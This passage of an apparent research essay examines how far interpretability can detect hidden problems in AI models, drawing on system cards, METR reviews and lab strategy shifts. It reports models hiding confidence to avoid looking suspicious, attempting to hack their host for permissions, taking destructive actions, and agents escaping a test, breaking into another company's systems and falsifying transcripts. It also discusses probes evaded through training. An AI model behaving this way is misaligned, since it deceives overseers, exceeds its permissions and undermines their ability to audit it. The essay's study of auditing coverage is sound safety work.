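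Anthropic also investigated cases where the model tried to hack the computer it was running on to gain more permissions. Dictionary latents for security risks and unsafe code were active during these attempts. Suppressing them made the model more aggressive, presumably because they helped the model recognise the action as something to avoid. The latents' descriptions were right about when they fire, but someone who relied on those descriptions and suppressed the latents to make the model safer would have made it more dangerous.

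A third technique was an activation verbalizer, a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words. After coming across the answers to a test, Mythos Preview answered a question correctly but stated low confidence. The verbalizer's description of its activations included the idea that high confidence would "look suspicious". This is a lead worth following up, though verbalizers tend to produce guesses when they can't interpret an activation.

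*Section 4a*, a third-party summary of the same card, describes these findings as part of a pattern in which the techniques regularly showed internal signs of rule violation and concealment during forbidden actions, even when the written reasoning contained none. Anthropic found no coherent misaligned goals, but did not treat the remaining risk as negligible. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Mythos 5 reports a similar result. The model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to complete a user's task, and interpretability analyses indicated that it represented these actions as transgressive.

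All of these results explain behaviour that Anthropic had already seen or suspected. Anthropic attributed the biggest recent change in its overall judgement to incidents in cybersecurity evaluations, not to these results. In its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, it raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low".

The evaluation group METR examined that estimate in October 2026, in its review of the misalignment section of Anthropic's risk report. METR's best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. It did not accept that Anthropic had covered enough to support that conclusion, calling the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

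Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 followed in November. They are one model with two levels of safeguards (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). The alignment part of their system card combines white-box evidence, which comes from inside the model, with behavioural tests, such as whether the model tries to protect its goals from retraining. It also reports that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so auditors who read the reasoning will miss more. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) tentatively agrees that the misalignment risk is still low. But he describes the process behind the risk categories as gathering a lot of data and then relying on "vibes", because the card doesn't state in advance what result would change the decision.

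Outside such cards, interpretability can be absent even when it would be most relevant. In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, investigated for six days, mainly using about 1,300 transcripts of what the agents had written. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, searched METR's 91-page report and found neither "interpretability" nor "activation". METR also found that agents had successfully falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. METR could not query the main model afterwards, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either, so nobody could have filled in this part of a map even with good tools.

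### What the laboratories are aiming for

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set a goal for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. Like "60% of features", "most" is hard to measure because the total is unknown, as nobody has a list of a model's real problems. AuditBench can show whether a method finds most of the problems planted in a model.

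At the end of that year, Google DeepMind's team moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where it can measure progress on a proxy task, a testable stand-in for a safety goal (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, 2025). The team recommends starting with the simplest methods, such as prompting, probing or reading the model's reasoning, and designing new ones only when those fail. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) cites Anthropic's work on evaluation awareness, in which simple steering worked better than more complex methods. In an interview quoted in *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, he says he sees no realistic way to understand enough for the robust guarantees that some people want. Wiblin, who conducted the interview, summarises Nanda's view as that the most ambitious version of the field is probably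 dead.

One commenter on the DeepMind post objects that it is nearly impossible to explain in advance how the most important breakthroughs will be useful, and that Newton and Darwin could not have done so. Proxy tasks have a more specific drawback for a map, because they direct attention to problems that someone has already named, and an unexplored area has no proxy task.

Anthropic has now made a similar change. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that his team used to aim mainly to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components. Over the past year it has shifted towards work likely to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. He gives the result on Mythos 5.2 as one reason, and notes that OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less monitorable than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. The team also increasingly investigates why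 models misbehaved in particular incidents. These changes are compatible with Amodei's goal, which was to detect problems rather than decompose models completely, but neither laboratory's team now mainly aims for a complete account of a model.

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, thinks that aim was mistaken from the start. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) compare AI models to the weather, which meteorologists predict without tracking individual molecules. They argue that because a model's weights fill terabytes, any explanation short enough for a person to understand will omit edge cases, where the danger often lies. They also list methods that seemed promising but then disappointed. In one case, DeepMind researchers spent months finding a group of components behind a single task in the 70-billion-parameter model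 Chinchilla, but the components worked less well when the task's format changed slightly.

Hendrycks and Hiscott's conclusion about length seems too strong, because a developer can use an explanation that no person could memorise if software can search it and test its predictions. Their point about edge cases is harder to answer. Earlier examples support it, such as the attention head that seemed to handle all years from 1000 to 1999 but stopped at 1986. They prefer to study patterns across many neurons that correspond to concepts such as honesty. Companies have since put probes of roughly this type into use, so those probes don't refute the essay. But researchers have to name a concept before they can look for its pattern, so this approach doesn't help with problems that nobody has named.

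Goodfire is the most optimistic of these groups. Its *On Optimism for Interpretability* cites an April 2025 update that made ChatGPT extremely flattering. OpenAI had tested the update before release but learned of the problem from users. Interest in Goodfire's approach has grown since Cammarata's essay, and The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI has discussed acquiring or partnering with Goodfire. Chris Potts of Stanford University, however, considers the essay little more than a hunch.

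Neurons have an advantage for mapping these failures, whoever is right about superposition, because we can count them and test a description of each one, as Tigges and colleagues did. The few neuron poles that Cammarata doesn't yet understand can be listed by layer and position. Such a list would still leave out attention and the ways neurons combine.

### How much a clean result is worth

Suppose we think there is a 10% chance that a model has a serious hidden problem, and an audit then finds nothing. If the audit detects 90% of such problems, the chance falls to 0.01/(0.01 + 0.90), or about 1%. If it detects only 30%, the chance is still 0.07/(0.07 + 0.90), or about 7%. The two audits would look the same in a report unless it included an estimate of coverage, the share of such problems an audit detects.

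The main danger of an incomplete map is that readers may take a blank area as a safe one. In *Whatever the Odds*, Henry (2026) quotes Nanda as optimistic that interpretability can demonstrate misalignment, "but failure to do so tells us little". Barez and colleagues likewise warn that safety guarantees based on incomplete understanding may fail unexpectedly.

Problems may also be more common in the map's blank areas than elsewhere. If a developer trains a model until a probe stops detecting deception, the training may remove the deception, or it may move the representation to where the probe can't read it. The probe detects nothing in either case. A method that finds 70% of planted problems could therefore find far fewer of the problems that remain after training that used the same method. Keeping some auditing methods out of training is a sensible precaution.

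Even a very incomplete map would help a developer decide what not to claim. If error nodes dominate on scrambled requests, the developer can say that it tested refusals of such requests but can't explain them, and do more behavioural testing there. If a deception probe has never been tried on conversations with a certain kind of customer, the developer shouldn't cite the lack of detections in those conversations in its safety case. A developer can make these statements without counting features or classifying every cause of failure, and outsiders can check them. METR, for example, could pick new prompts from an area the developer has marked as understood and see whether the developer's predictions hold.

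A developer has an incentive to leave poorly understood areas off the map, or to draw the categories so broadly that poorly understood prompts are hidden among well-understood ones. Fixing the categories and pass marks before the audit would make both harder. It would also answer Mowshowitz's complaint, because everyone would know beforehand which result should delay a release.
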